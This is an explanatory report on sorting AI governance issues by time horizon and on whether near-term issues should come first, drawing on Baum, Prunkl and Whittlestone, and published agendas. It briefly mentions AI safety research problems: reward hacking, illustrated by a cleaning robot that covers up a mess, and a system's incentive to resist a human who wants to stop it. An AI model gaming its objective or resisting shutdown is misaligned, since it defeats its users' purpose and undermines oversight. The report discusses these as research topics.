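# Sorting AI governance issues by time horizon, and whether to address near-term issues first

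## What sorting by time horizon is, and how the dispute over it began

AI governance is the work of deciding how people may build and use artificial intelligence (AI), and of setting up the laws, standards, agencies and agreements that hold people to those decisions. Its issues range from a bank's use of software to judge loan applications to the possibility that engineers will one day build machines nobody can control. Many governments and organisations that work on AI governance sort the issues on their agendas by time. Near-term issues are those that AI already raises or soon will. Long-term issues are those expected later, or only from much more capable AI (authors differ on which they mean). Mid-term issues lie between, often five to ten years ahead. Many people who sort issues this way also argue that governance should deal with near-term issues before long-term ones, which this report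 calls the near-term-first claim.

A near-term example is a lending program that may never receive an applicant's race, yet can turn people down based on postcodes and other details that stand in for race. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, described this problem in an October 2016 interview with Scientific American, *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, and thought a person would find it very hard to detect. For the mid-term, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, suggest exploring what whole sectors might look like in five to ten years if current trends in AI continue. A labour ministry might do this for accountancy and plan its retraining schemes accordingly. The usual long-term example is whether people could keep control of a superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an intellect far beyond the best human minds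 in practically every field.

National governments, international bodies such as the United Nations, research groups and campaigners all draw up agendas, and they choose very differently. Prunkl and Whittlestone place the research institute AI Now squarely among the immediate effects of existing systems, and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI mostly among long-run effects. Some agendas mix the horizons. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, sent the US government a list on which a compulsory off-switch for all advanced AI systems stands close to antitrust enforcement against technology monopolies. Outsiders also feed official agendas. When the White House asked for comments on AI in June 2016 it received 161 responses, and the selection in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) runs from Boeing and the US Chamber of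 Commerce to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the long-term risks.)

None of these bodies has the people or the time to pursue everything, and expertise is even scarcer. Seth Baum (2016), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote that governments had little capacity to make good AI policy. He blamed weak links between officials and computer scientists, private salaries that kept experts out of public service, and libertarian leanings in the technology world.

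### Three versions of the near-term-first claim

People who say "near-term first" may want work on near-term issues to start earlier, want those issues to get the larger share of money and attention, or want governments and researchers to work on nothing else for now.

Suppose an agency has ten posts to fill and two issues to address, biased lending and the control of very capable AI. It could assign two people to lending in January and hire eight for control in July, so that lending starts earlier but gets the smaller share of staff. It could assign eight people to lending and two to control on the same day, so that lending gets the larger share but no head start. Or it could assign all ten to lending and leave control alone until something changes. For as long as that arrangement lasts, lending has both the head start and the larger share, so a sound argument for working only on lending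 also supports starting it first and giving it more staff. An argument for either of those milder proposals does not support working only on lending.

Starting with near-term issues, spending more on them, and working on nothing else each need a different argument. The fact that banks are wrongly refusing people loans today is a good reason to start on lending at once, but not to spend more on lending than on control, since the lending rule may take little work to write. Baum (2018) gives an argument for the larger share in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, which is that emphasising near-term AI will often be more effective in practice because AI researchers and policymakers are more interested in it. Baum did not conclude that anyone should drop the long-term issues, and spent much of the paper on work that would serve both. Working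 on nothing but near-term issues is justified only if work done now on the distant issue would achieve nothing, or so little that almost any near-term use of the same people would achieve more. Much of the early dispute was about that premise, though the participants seldom put it that way.

### The dispute of 2014 to 2017

Warnings about machines surpassing their makers date from the 1960s. When early forecasts of human-level AI failed, Baum recounts, most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks, and some feared they would lose respectability if they worked on anything more ambitious. Interest revived with the success of deep learning, in which layered networks learn patterns from large amounts of data, and with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The book argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could do unlimited harm and that work on preventing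 this should begin well in advance. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking publicly took up the theme. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reports that a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists found that they strongly expected machines able to do most human jobs within the century, though they thought it very hard to say when.

The best-known retort came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015, Ng told a reporter in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that there was no more reason to work on preventing evil AI than on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Ng said that such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and did not know "how to productively work on that". Ng worried more about jobs. A year later, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*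 (Higginbotham, 2016) reported Ng's prediction that AI would replace jobs within a couple of years, and Ng's suggestion of a basic income, or payments to people who study, to reduce the harm. At the same event Ng repeated the line about Mars but added, "I don't object to people starting committees to study this". By 2016, then, Ng was mainly declining to join such work, even though the Mars comparison seems to sum up the case for working only on near-term issues.

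Of Ng's two claims, the second was already doubtful at the time. In its comments to the White House, as MIRI excerpted them, Bostrom's institute listed four research topics as ready to start. They were:

- scalable oversight, or keeping a learning system to its intended behaviour when feedback is sparse;
- interruptibility, or removing a system's incentive to resist a human who wants to stop it;
- reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective and defeats the purpose;
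- value learning, or inferring what users want when they do not say so.

X, a sister company of Google, also sent in comments, and it named reward hacking and scalable oversight among the right problems to work on for safer products. Its example was a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it. At least half of the institute's list was therefore worth working on whether one cared about near-term or long-term issues, so the comparison to overpopulation on Mars fits those problems poorly. These were research problems, though, and it is a separate question whether a government could do anything equally concrete about superintelligence in 2016.

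In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across US agencies, judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not those fears were justified. The committee thought the best way to build capacity for the speculative risks was to address the security, privacy and safety risks already visible, while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities. It accepted that prudence required some attention to harmful superintelligence, but said such concerns "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI".

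This is a claim about proportions that leaves some room for the distant issue, which may be why people on both sides could accept it. MIRI called the result "very promising" and singled out the recommendation to invest in longer-term research. Etzioni, who thought the fears were overblown, credited the same document with calming some of the media coverage.

The committee's conclusion depended on two premises. The first was that general AI was far off. The council's covering letter called it very unlikely within 20 years, and the committee endorsed what it took to be the private-sector consensus of "at least decades". But a footnote gave expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries ahead, and the committee noted that progress since about 2010 had surprised the experts. On one popular image-recognition test, for example, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent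 in 2015, against a human rate of 5 percent. The second premise was that the same policies would suit both cases. The committee stated this as an assessment and did not examine the policies individually in that passage. The premise is plausible for training officials or securing software, but much less so for a measure that makes sense only if very capable AI is on the way, such as an official test that a powerful system must pass before release.

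President Barack Obama made a similar argument in an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quoted. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, and considered it somewhat prudent to watch for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. He thought that if it came over three or five decades, later generations would see it coming and work it out. Waiting and watching is reasonable if the warning comes before preparations need to begin, and three or five decades would leave a lot of time for that.

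Three weeks before the White House document appeared, Etzioni argued in *MIT Technology Review* that few real experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. The argument rested on a survey described in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In March 2016 the main professional association for AI researchers sent 193 of its fellows one question, asking when "we will achieve Superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Etzioni was more careful in the Scientific American interview, conceding that AI might well doom the human race over a thousand years but saying that this discussion should not distract people from jobs and weapons.

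The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited researchers about the danger, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or catastrophically bad for humanity. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's survey but was still worried. Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early date either, and he explicitly says in *Superintelligence* that he is not claiming a breakthrough is close. They added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

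Dafoe and Russell were right that a risk can deserve work now even if it is expected to arrive late, so a survey of expected dates cannot show that it deserves none. But their reply does not establish whether this risk deserved early work, how much it deserved, or what anyone could usefully have done in 2016. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. That example is striking but hand-picked, and the National Science and Technology Council gave an example of the opposite error. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. Prunkl and Whittlestone later concluded that Etzioni and Bostrom had talked past each other, and that their real disagreement was over how important and how tractable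 work on superintelligence was at the time. In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for a personal jibe at Bostrom and left time to settle the rest.

Baum named the two camps presentists and futurists, and part of the literature adopted the names. Presentists hold that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists hold that it should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI. Baum based these descriptions on reading and on dealings with both groups, not on a survey, and noted that some experts accept both claims. The claims are compatible because neither requires that attention go only to one kind of AI.

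Motives also vary within each camp. Some futurists want to build general intelligence because it is a long-standing ambition of their science. Others believe that future lives count equally with present ones, and focus on AI because it might affect so many of them. Among the presentists, many engineers distrust speculation they cannot test, while critics such as Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, want action on the sexism and racism that existing systems can bring into policing and hiring. In a 2016 newspaper article, Crawford called the alarm about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems" of the present. Ng and Crawford are both presentists on this scheme, but Ng argued that work on the distant problem would be fruitless, while Crawford made the testable factual claim that it did harm by drawing attention away from current problems.

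The setting has since changed. In May 2026, the White House was considering a working group to oversee the testing of powerful AI systems before their release, according to Hardin (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, who cited the *New York Times*. In July, a group of authors called for an international deal to slow the race to superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted one of them hoping to spread its development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". Sceptics' arguments have shifted too. In 2015, Ng objected mainly that the danger was too distant to work on. By September 2026, he was also describing the extinction warnings as a publicity wave meant to shape regulation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. The same month, Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Jensen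 Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, questioned the motives of those who wanted a slowdown. He also put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero, which would take that risk off the agenda whatever its date.

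## Choosing what "near" and "far" measure

Etzioni and Ng both treated superintelligence as too distant to work on, but Etzioni counted years, whereas Ng's comparison with Mars was mainly about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem. A distant event can be easier to work on than a near one. Astronomers can predict an eclipse sixty years ahead to the minute, while a financial crash may be a week away without anyone knowing. Anyone who sorts issues into near and far therefore has to choose a measure first.

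Most people who use the labels don't say which measure they chose. Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, noted that discussions of near-term and long-term AI often leave both terms imprecise, and they still do. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, write that they take "current, short-term, mid-term, as well as long-term risks" seriously, but don't say where one group ends and the next begins. They apply "long-term" both to the risks of a hypothetical superintelligence and to environmental damage from the energy that companies use in racing to build one, although companies are using that energy now and only the damage is slow. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites a participant in the debate who used "long-term risks" and "doomsday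 scenarios" interchangeably and contrasted both with "tangible" risks. In that usage, "long-term" partly describes how speculative and severe a risk is.

### Baum's six dimensions

Baum lists six dimensions along which someone could separate near, middle and far:

- calendar time, where each band runs from one year to another;
- feasibility, from what engineers can already build to what would be hardest to achieve;
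- certainty, from what engineers clearly can build to what is most speculative;
- capability, from the least to the most sophisticated AI;
- size of impact, from the mildest effects on the world to the most extreme;
- urgency, from the most pressing issues to the least.

Baum qualifies the last two with "arguably." Size of impact is hard to measure because there are at least three ways to count it. The first, which Baum uses, compares the effect of each period's AI on the society of that period. By this method, near-term AI probably has the mildest effects, because later systems will be more capable and more widely used. The second counts only people alive today, or discounts future harms as economists often do, and near-term AI may then have the largest impact. (At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a harm thirty years away counts for less than a quarter of the same harm today.) The third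 also counts the effects of each period's AI on all later periods, which makes near-term and mid-term AI look more important than Baum's method does.

The two camps tend to favour different dimensions. By Baum's account, presentists stress feasibility, certainty and urgency. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, for instance, argued that AI already poses pressing challenges "in the very short term". Futurists stress capability and impact, and often cite the mathematician I.J. Good's remark that an ultraintelligent machine could be "the last invention that man need ever make". Few people on either side define their terms by date, though Baum names Etzioni as an exception. A presentist and a futurist can therefore agree on the facts about an issue and still disagree about whether it is near.

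Baum thinks there may be no single correct choice, since a programmer and a policymaker may need different definitions. Baum defines near-term AI by feasibility and long-term AI by capability. Near-term AI already exists, or developers are actively building it with a clear path to completion and use, so it needs no major research breakthrough. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. Baum concedes that words such as "clear" and "major" are vague. Baum also considers defining long-term AI by its transformative effects on society, but observes that the AI of 2020 arguably met that definition already.

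Baum admits that using two dimensions blurs the chronology. First, near-term AI can stay in use for a very long time. The US Air Force plans to fly the B-52H bomber, built in the 1960s, through the 2050s. If it installed current targeting algorithms and never replaced them, they would count as near-term AI and still be in use well after Etzioni's 25-year horizon. This is plausible, because a 2016 report found some US nuclear weapon systems still using eight-inch floppy disks of 1970s design. Second, long-term AI might come soon. Surveys of AI researchers had produced estimates of when it would arrive that were spread over many decades, some of them early.

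Baum's definitions also overlap once developers have a clear path to human-level AI. That system is then near-term by the first definition and long-term by the second, and the middle band is empty. An agency using these definitions would need to notice when that happened, because it might otherwise keep treating the control of such systems as an issue for later.

### Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions

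Prunkl and Whittlestone, writing about research priorities in the same year, reduced the differences to four. Capabilities concerns whether a researcher studies current systems or much more advanced ones. Impacts concerns whether the researcher studies immediate effects on society or effects much further ahead. Certainty runs from well-understood issues to speculative ones, and extremity concerns whether to study effects of every size or prioritize very large ones. (Baum used "impacts" to mean the size of effects, which Prunkl and Whittlestone call extremity.) They argue that only capabilities and impacts concern time, and that the other two are better understood as reasons for picking a topic.

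To show how writers combine the four dimensions, Prunkl and Whittlestone arranged phrases from five publications in a table, with a row for each dimension and a column for each label. Some publications defined the two labels by different dimensions. *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017) defined short-term issues as those "society is grappling with today", which concerns when people feel the effects, and long-term issues as those that appear, or become far more serious, only once AI is "much more advanced", which concerns capability. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) contrasted "immediate or imminent challenges" with longer-term concerns that are "less certain", so Prunkl and Whittlestone put the second phrase in two rows. They left one near-term cell empty because none of the definitions they quoted identified near-term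 issues as the small ones. The long-term cell in the same row holds a phrase about existential risk.

Five hand-picked publications cannot show how common the mixing is. But several of these authors wrote specifically to explain the distinction, and people who use the terms casually are unlikely to be more careful.

Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that "near-term" and "long-term" each name a cluster of features. People call an issue near-term when it tends to arise now or soon, from current or foreseeable systems, with mostly immediate consequences. They call it long-term when it tends to arise far in the future, from large advances in AI, with severe and very long-lasting consequences. The labels work well enough for an issue that has all the features of one cluster, such as a lending program that turns down applicants this week, but they fail for an issue with some features of each.

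The two researchers drew a plot to make room for such issues, with capabilities running from left to right and impacts from bottom to top. Immediate effects of current systems go in the bottom left corner, and distant effects of very advanced systems go in the top right. Long-run effects of current systems, which neither cluster covers, go in the top left. Prunkl and Whittlestone place most of their own research there because they think others have neglected it. The work of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI spans the top of the plot from left to right, so classifying it all as work on advanced AI would misdescribe much of it. The bottom right corner, for immediate effects of much more advanced systems, must stay empty until such systems are close, so the axes are not fully independent. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge this and add that no two-dimensional plot can capture why people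 hold the priorities they do.

### A middle band without dates

Parson, Re and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, defined the middle band by AI's effects on society. The paper introduced a law-school project at the University of California, Los Angeles. They had noticed a wide gap between work on current applications and work on existential risk.

Their lower boundary depends on who makes decisions. They observe that companies and agencies now mostly fit AI into existing decisions by existing actors, as when a program advises a doctor or supports a court, but they see no reason to expect this to last. The middle band begins when AI works at a greater scale, with related changes in scope, complexity and integration. AI could then do familiar jobs at such a scale that it takes power from current decision-makers. It could also take over things that no single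 actor now controls, such as market outcomes or social norms, or do things that nobody does at all. The upper boundary depends on human control. People still develop and direct AI to a substantial degree in the middle band, but AI sets its own direction in the far band.

If a shop buys software that recommends prices, that is a near-term matter, and a regulator who objects to the prices knows whom to contact. If one system set prices and allocated supplies across a whole industry, it would be doing the work of a market and would belong in the middle band, even if someone deployed it next year. Competition and consumer laws are mostly written for cases where a seller makes the decisions, so this boundary marks roughly where officials should expect existing rules to stop fitting.

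Parson and colleagues concede that the middle band is "a bit diffuse in its boundaries", and Baum raises two quibbles. First, AI arguably operates at large scale already. Second, very advanced AI would not necessarily escape human control, and many people who study it are trying to ensure that it doesn't. Baum still calls the definition reasonable for governance. The second quibble seems more serious, because a highly capable system that stayed under control would remain in the middle band indefinitely, however much it changed the world.

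### Facial recognition under each measure

Brundage's 2017 list of short-term issues included "increasingly automated surveillance", an example that remains relevant. In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police tested cameras for six months, mounted on structures such as lampposts, that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. More than 470,000 people passed them and the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force planned to install such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found that local councils have also started using the technology, with North Tyneside and Preston each operating more than 100 cameras equipped with it. In November 2026 the British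 government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

All of this is happening now, but some of its effects may take decades. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024), in *Privacy Nicks*, describe how privacy could erode this slowly under US law. A "nick" is an intrusion too small to cause obvious harm, such as one more doorbell camera. Lawmakers and judges ignore nicks because they look for a definite injury, and people get used to them. Legal protection depends partly on how much privacy people reasonably expect, so it weakens as their expectations fall, and the next, larger intrusion looks small by comparison. Hartzog and colleagues think that without firm limits, people will slowly and irreversibly lose their privacy. The essay *How Online Privacy Is Like Fishing* makes a similar argument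 with an analogy from fisheries science. Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so none of them saw how far the total had fallen. If people judge privacy by what was normal in their youth, the full loss becomes visible only over several generations.

There is good evidence that the effects of surveillance can outlast it by a couple of decades. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared parts of East Germany where the Stasi, the secret police, had more or fewer informers. It found that heavier spying led to persistently lower trust in other people and in institutions after reunification, and to lower incomes. The 2016 version of the study traced economic effects through the 1990s and 2000s. This is weaker evidence about cameras in Preston, since the Stasi used human informers in a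 dictatorship, and the study measured trust and economic outcomes, not what people consider private. *Normalizing Surveillance* (2021), which raises the same worry about people growing used to being watched, accepts that its field needs better evidence to answer sceptics of its "most disturbing and speculative claims".

The band therefore depends on the measure:

| Measure | Facial recognition and its effect on privacy norms | Band |
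|---|---|---|
| Date of first use | Police and councils use it now | Near |
| Date of the full effect | Norms may shift over decades | Far |
| Feasibility | It needs no research breakthrough | Near |
| Capability of the AI | It matches faces and has no general intelligence | Near |
| Certainty | The scanning is well documented, the lasting shift in norms much less so | Near for the scanning, far for the norms |
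| Size of impact (extremity) | Slight for most passers-by, possibly large when summed over generations | Near or far, depending on the method of counting |
| Urgency | Strict limits may get harder to pass as people adjust | Near |
| Scale and integration (Parson and colleagues) | One force checking a watchlist supports existing decisions, while a linked national network might reshape social norms | Near, moving to middle |

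The second row and the urgency row matter most for the near-term-first claim. If Hartzog and colleagues are right, the worst effect arrives late but must be prevented early. An agency that ranked issues by when a technology was first used would rightly put facial recognition at the top of its list, but might then deal only with the harms already visible, such as wrongful arrests. The campaign group Big Brother Watch cites a man whom police arrested after a false match. A more accurate system would fix that problem but would not stop the drift in norms, or would speed it up by making the cameras more acceptable.

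The example may also count against Brundage's claim that most policy decisions about near-term narrow AI are unlikely to have extremely long-lasting implications in themselves, depending on what counts as long. Twenty years of lower trust is a long time to a privacy regulator, but a short time to someone mainly concerned with whether humanity survives the next thousand years. Prunkl and Whittlestone do not say how many years make an impact long-term, so two people could place the same cameras at different heights on their plot.

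### Matching the measure to the decision

Measuring by date suits budgets, staffing and legislation, which run on calendars. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* suggests looking 5 to 15 years ahead, where effects are close enough to current trends for people to prepare but not yet too entrenched to change. But using dates requires forecasting when each issue will arrive, and redoing the forecast as the years pass.

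Feasibility is a useful measure for a regulator deciding what to inspect, because the product exists or soon will. But an agenda based only on feasibility will be reactive. The same essay points out that algorithmic bias was widely recognised only after well-publicised failures. Certainty helps in choosing between a binding rule and more research, but waiting for it makes change harder. Parson and colleagues describe this familiar problem in technology policy, which the essay calls the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's effects to manage them well, but by the time the effects are clear, people have a stake in the technology and resist changes.

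Capability is the best measure for a rule that should take effect when a system can do something dangerous, whatever the year. Specific abilities work better here than a general milestone such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that different definitions of AGI imply different timelines, and that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI under any of them. It says this is why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie their extra safety measures to particular dangerous capabilities. It also warns that a system may reach AGI-level performance inside a company well before the public can use it, so capability is a poor guide to when effects such as job losses will spread.

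Size of impact is relevant to how to divide money between issues. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes three levels of transformative AI, each tied to a different degree of societal change, partly because AI could have very large effects without reaching human-level ability. Urgency is the only measure that should not define a band if the aim is to decide which issues to address first. If "near-term" means "urgent", then "deal with near-term issues first" is true by definition and doesn't help identify which issues are urgent.

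An agenda that defines one band by date and another by capability can leave some issues under no heading and put others under two. If the two headings are "near-term: to 2028" and "long-term: AGI", a harm that ordinary software will cause in 2035 fits under neither, so no team is responsible for it. AGI in 2028 would fit under both, and the near-term team might assume that the long-term team was handling it. Readers can check any agenda for this problem by asking where it would place a harm that current technology will cause in ten years, and where it would place a very capable system that is two years away.

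There is still a case for the simple labels. Brundage admitted that the distinction was "not very solid" but called it a "useful preliminary distinction" because it reflected a common view that human-level AI was unlikely in the very near term. While that view held, sorting issues by date usually gave the same result as sorting them by capability, and a writer could mix the two without much harm. Mixing them becomes less reliable the sooner people expect very capable AI. Brundage warned that issues on the long-term list might arise sooner than many expected, while the most severe economic effects might take longer than the safety risks.

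Rating every issue on every measure would also be slow. With fifty issues and Baum's six dimensions, an agency would have to make 300 judgements, many of them guesses. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask only that people who use the labels say whether they mean the timing of the effects or the sophistication of the AI, and treat both as matters of degree, which would take much less work. An agency could split an issue like facial recognition into two entries, one for false matches and one for the slow change in what people will accept, and give each its own date.

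## Placing issues in bands: how published agendas differ

Published agendas for AI governance mostly agree about the ends of the scale, with privacy and biased software as near-term issues and machines beyond human control as a long-term one. They disagree about much of what lies between, and sometimes put the same issue at opposite ends.

Six schemes published between 2017 and 2026 differ widely in how they sort issues. *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (2017), by Gasser and Almeida at Harvard, puts policy instruments in time order but gives the issues no dates. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, lists issues under two headings. *How can we deal with AI risks?* sorts risks into three bands by how well people understand them. Jovan Kurbalija, head of Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats, wrote it in November 2023, the week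 after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, includes remarks by Daniela Rus, director of the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who also names three bands.

The other two schemes have no middle band. *The Global Risks Report 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026) gives survey ratings of how severe AI and 32 other global risks would be over two years and over ten. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) divides AI safety into "proximate" and "structural" concerns and uses the split to study African governments' policies.

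| Scheme | What decides the band | Near | Middle | Far | Order of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasser and Almeida, 2017 | When to develop an instrument | Standards and principles for algorithms | National laws on mature applications | National laws on mature applications | Standards before laws |
| *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, 2019 | How imminent and how certain the issue is | Privacy, algorithmic bias | No such band | Broad superhuman capabilities, wide-scale loss of jobs | No order; connect the two |
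| Kurbalija, 2023 | How well people understand the risk | Loss of jobs, data and intellectual property, loss of human agency, mass-produced fakes, misuse in education, cybersecurity | Monopoly over AI knowledge, in 5 to 10 years | Extinction | Address all three |
| Rus, in ITU, 2025 | Time, without dates | Privacy breaches, misinformation, cyberattacks | Impact on jobs, erosion of expertise | Climate impacts, potential loss of human agency | None given |
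| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Average severity rating | AI 30th of 33 risks over two years | No such band | AI 5th of 33 risks over ten years | None given |
| Iluobe and Selvan, 2026 | Existing or more capable AI, and how tractable the risk is | Disinformation, surveillance, bias, cybercrime, labour disruption | No such band | Concentrated power, weaker democratic accountability and oversight, misaligned systems | Neither first, but more attention to structural risks |

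The agendas agree most in the near-term column. Every agenda that lists issues there includes privacy, bias or misinformation, and Prunkl and Whittlestone found much the same examples in the earlier literature, along with self-driving car accidents and autonomous weapons. These problems have already led to incidents. In Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and social media bots helped to inflame ethnic tensions, and OpenAI later documented attempts to use software like its own to influence a presidential election in Ghana. Iluobe and Selvan, who cite both cases, add that such harms are politically visible because deepfakes often target politicians. The agreement is therefore good evidence that these harms are easy to see, but weak evidence of how important they are compared with the other issues in the table.

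### Instruments in time order

Gasser and Almeida's row differs from the others because it shows when to develop each kind of rule. Their model has three layers. The technical layer covers data and algorithms, the ethical layer holds principles that apply to every kind of AI, and the social and legal layer is where states create institutions and assign responsibility. They suggest that near-term work could concentrate on standards and principles for algorithms, and that states could write specific laws for mature applications in the mid and long term.

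One of their examples is an insurer whose software charges some customers more because of their gender or age. Auditing standards would help an inspector detect this, a principle of equal treatment would establish why it is wrong, and a later law could build on both. The same issue appears in every band, with a different instrument each time. An official who copied only the last step, the law, into an agenda would list unfair premiums as a long-term issue, although customers are paying them now.

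Gasser and Almeida wrote that existing AI already raised problems that deserved attention in the present. They put laws later because regulating ahead of time is difficult in any industry, and because AI in 2017 was still developing. But they also praised a law that came early. In 2016 the EU had adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, which gave people a limited right to an explanation of automated decisions.

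The sequence fits job loss badly. Gasser and Almeida include labour displacement in a list of issues they took from a policy roadmap, along with the effect on public finances if robots pay no taxes. A technical standard does little for a clerk who has lost their job. Retraining grants, unemployment benefits and new taxes mostly need legislation, so a government that followed the order literally would help the clerk last. Gasser and Almeida probably did not mean the order to be followed that literally, since they call the model a heuristic and discuss timing in only two sentences, both tentative.

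### Job loss

Kurbalija puts the loss of jobs in the short term, Rus puts the impact on jobs in the medium term, and Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh put it in the long term.

The date of writing explains some of this. Baum points out in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* that the bands are relative to when the author is writing. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote more than three years before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and Kurbalija wrote a year after it. But dates don't explain everything, because job loss doesn't get steadily nearer in later publications. Rus placed it further off in 2025 than Kurbalija had in 2023, and Ng had already treated it as near in 2016.

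The authors also mean different things by job loss. Baum quotes Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh as writing of "wide-scale loss of jobs", whereas Kurbalija writes only of the loss of jobs. A few thousand redundancies among translators would fit Kurbalija's description but not theirs. Baum notes that the most widespread losses may require AGI, and quotes the writer Martin Ford, who found it hard to imagine what work would remain for people if machines could think and conceive new ideas as well as humans do. Yet Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh listed job loss separately from superintelligence, and Baum treats it as a case where narrow AI might matter in the long term.

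The agendas also sort issues by different measures. Kurbalija's near-term band holds risks that people already know and that existing regulatory tools can often address. Job loss fits there, even if the largest wave of it is years away, because machines have been putting people out of work for two centuries and most rich countries have unemployment insurance. The long-term band in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* holds concerns that are "less certain", and job loss fits there too, because its eventual scale was very uncertain in 2019. The same person could therefore consistently place job loss in the near-term band when sorting by familiarity and in the long-term band when sorting by certainty about its scale.

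All three placements of job loss could be right. Some people lose work now, whole occupations shrink over the following years, and total employment falls much later, if ever. As with facial recognition, an agency would do better with at least two entries than with a single line for "jobs". Layoffs in particular occupations call for retraining and benefits, and officials can track them in employment statistics. A lasting fall in total employment would threaten the income tax that pays for those benefits. That is a matter for the finance ministry and would take much longer to prepare for.

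The World Economic Forum's survey does not show which band AI's effect on jobs belongs in. Respondents ranked "lack of economic opportunity or unemployment", a separate risk in the survey, 13th over two years, but that risk includes unemployment from every cause. The Forum discusses AI's effects on labour markets in a chapter about the next decade.

### Loss of human agency

Kurbalija lists the loss of human agency as a short-term risk, while Rus lists its potential loss as a long-term one. The date of writing cannot explain the difference. Rus wrote only two years later, and AI became more capable in that time, which if anything should have made the risk seem nearer.

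Neither text defines agency, so the word most likely covers two things. Kurbalija's long-term band already includes the possibility that AI will "evolve from servant to master", which would be a nearly total loss of human agency, so the short-term entry presumably refers to something smaller, such as people letting software choose what they read or whom they hire. Loi and colleagues also treat a personal form of the problem as immediate, warning that AI may threaten its users' autonomy by manipulating their emotions. Iluobe and Selvan, by contrast, place the weakening of human oversight across a society among the structural risks.

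Rus may have had a gradual process in mind, in which the medium-term entry, the erosion of expertise, leads to the long-term loss. A radiologist who has read scans only with software for fifteen years may no longer be able to tell when the software is wrong. The hospital would still have a human making the final decision, but that person would be a poor check on the software. If Rus meant this, training rules that keep doctors in practice belong in the middle band, even though they are meant to prevent a loss in the far one. This is a guess, since the ITU gives each of Rus's bands a single line.

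The time band for an agency issue depends mainly on whose agency is at stake. A consumer regulator can act on manipulative chatbots without deciding whether AI will one day run the economy. If an agenda lists the issue only as "loss of human agency", it might be assigned to that regulator, to a defence ministry or to nobody.

### Monopoly, and converting bands into dates

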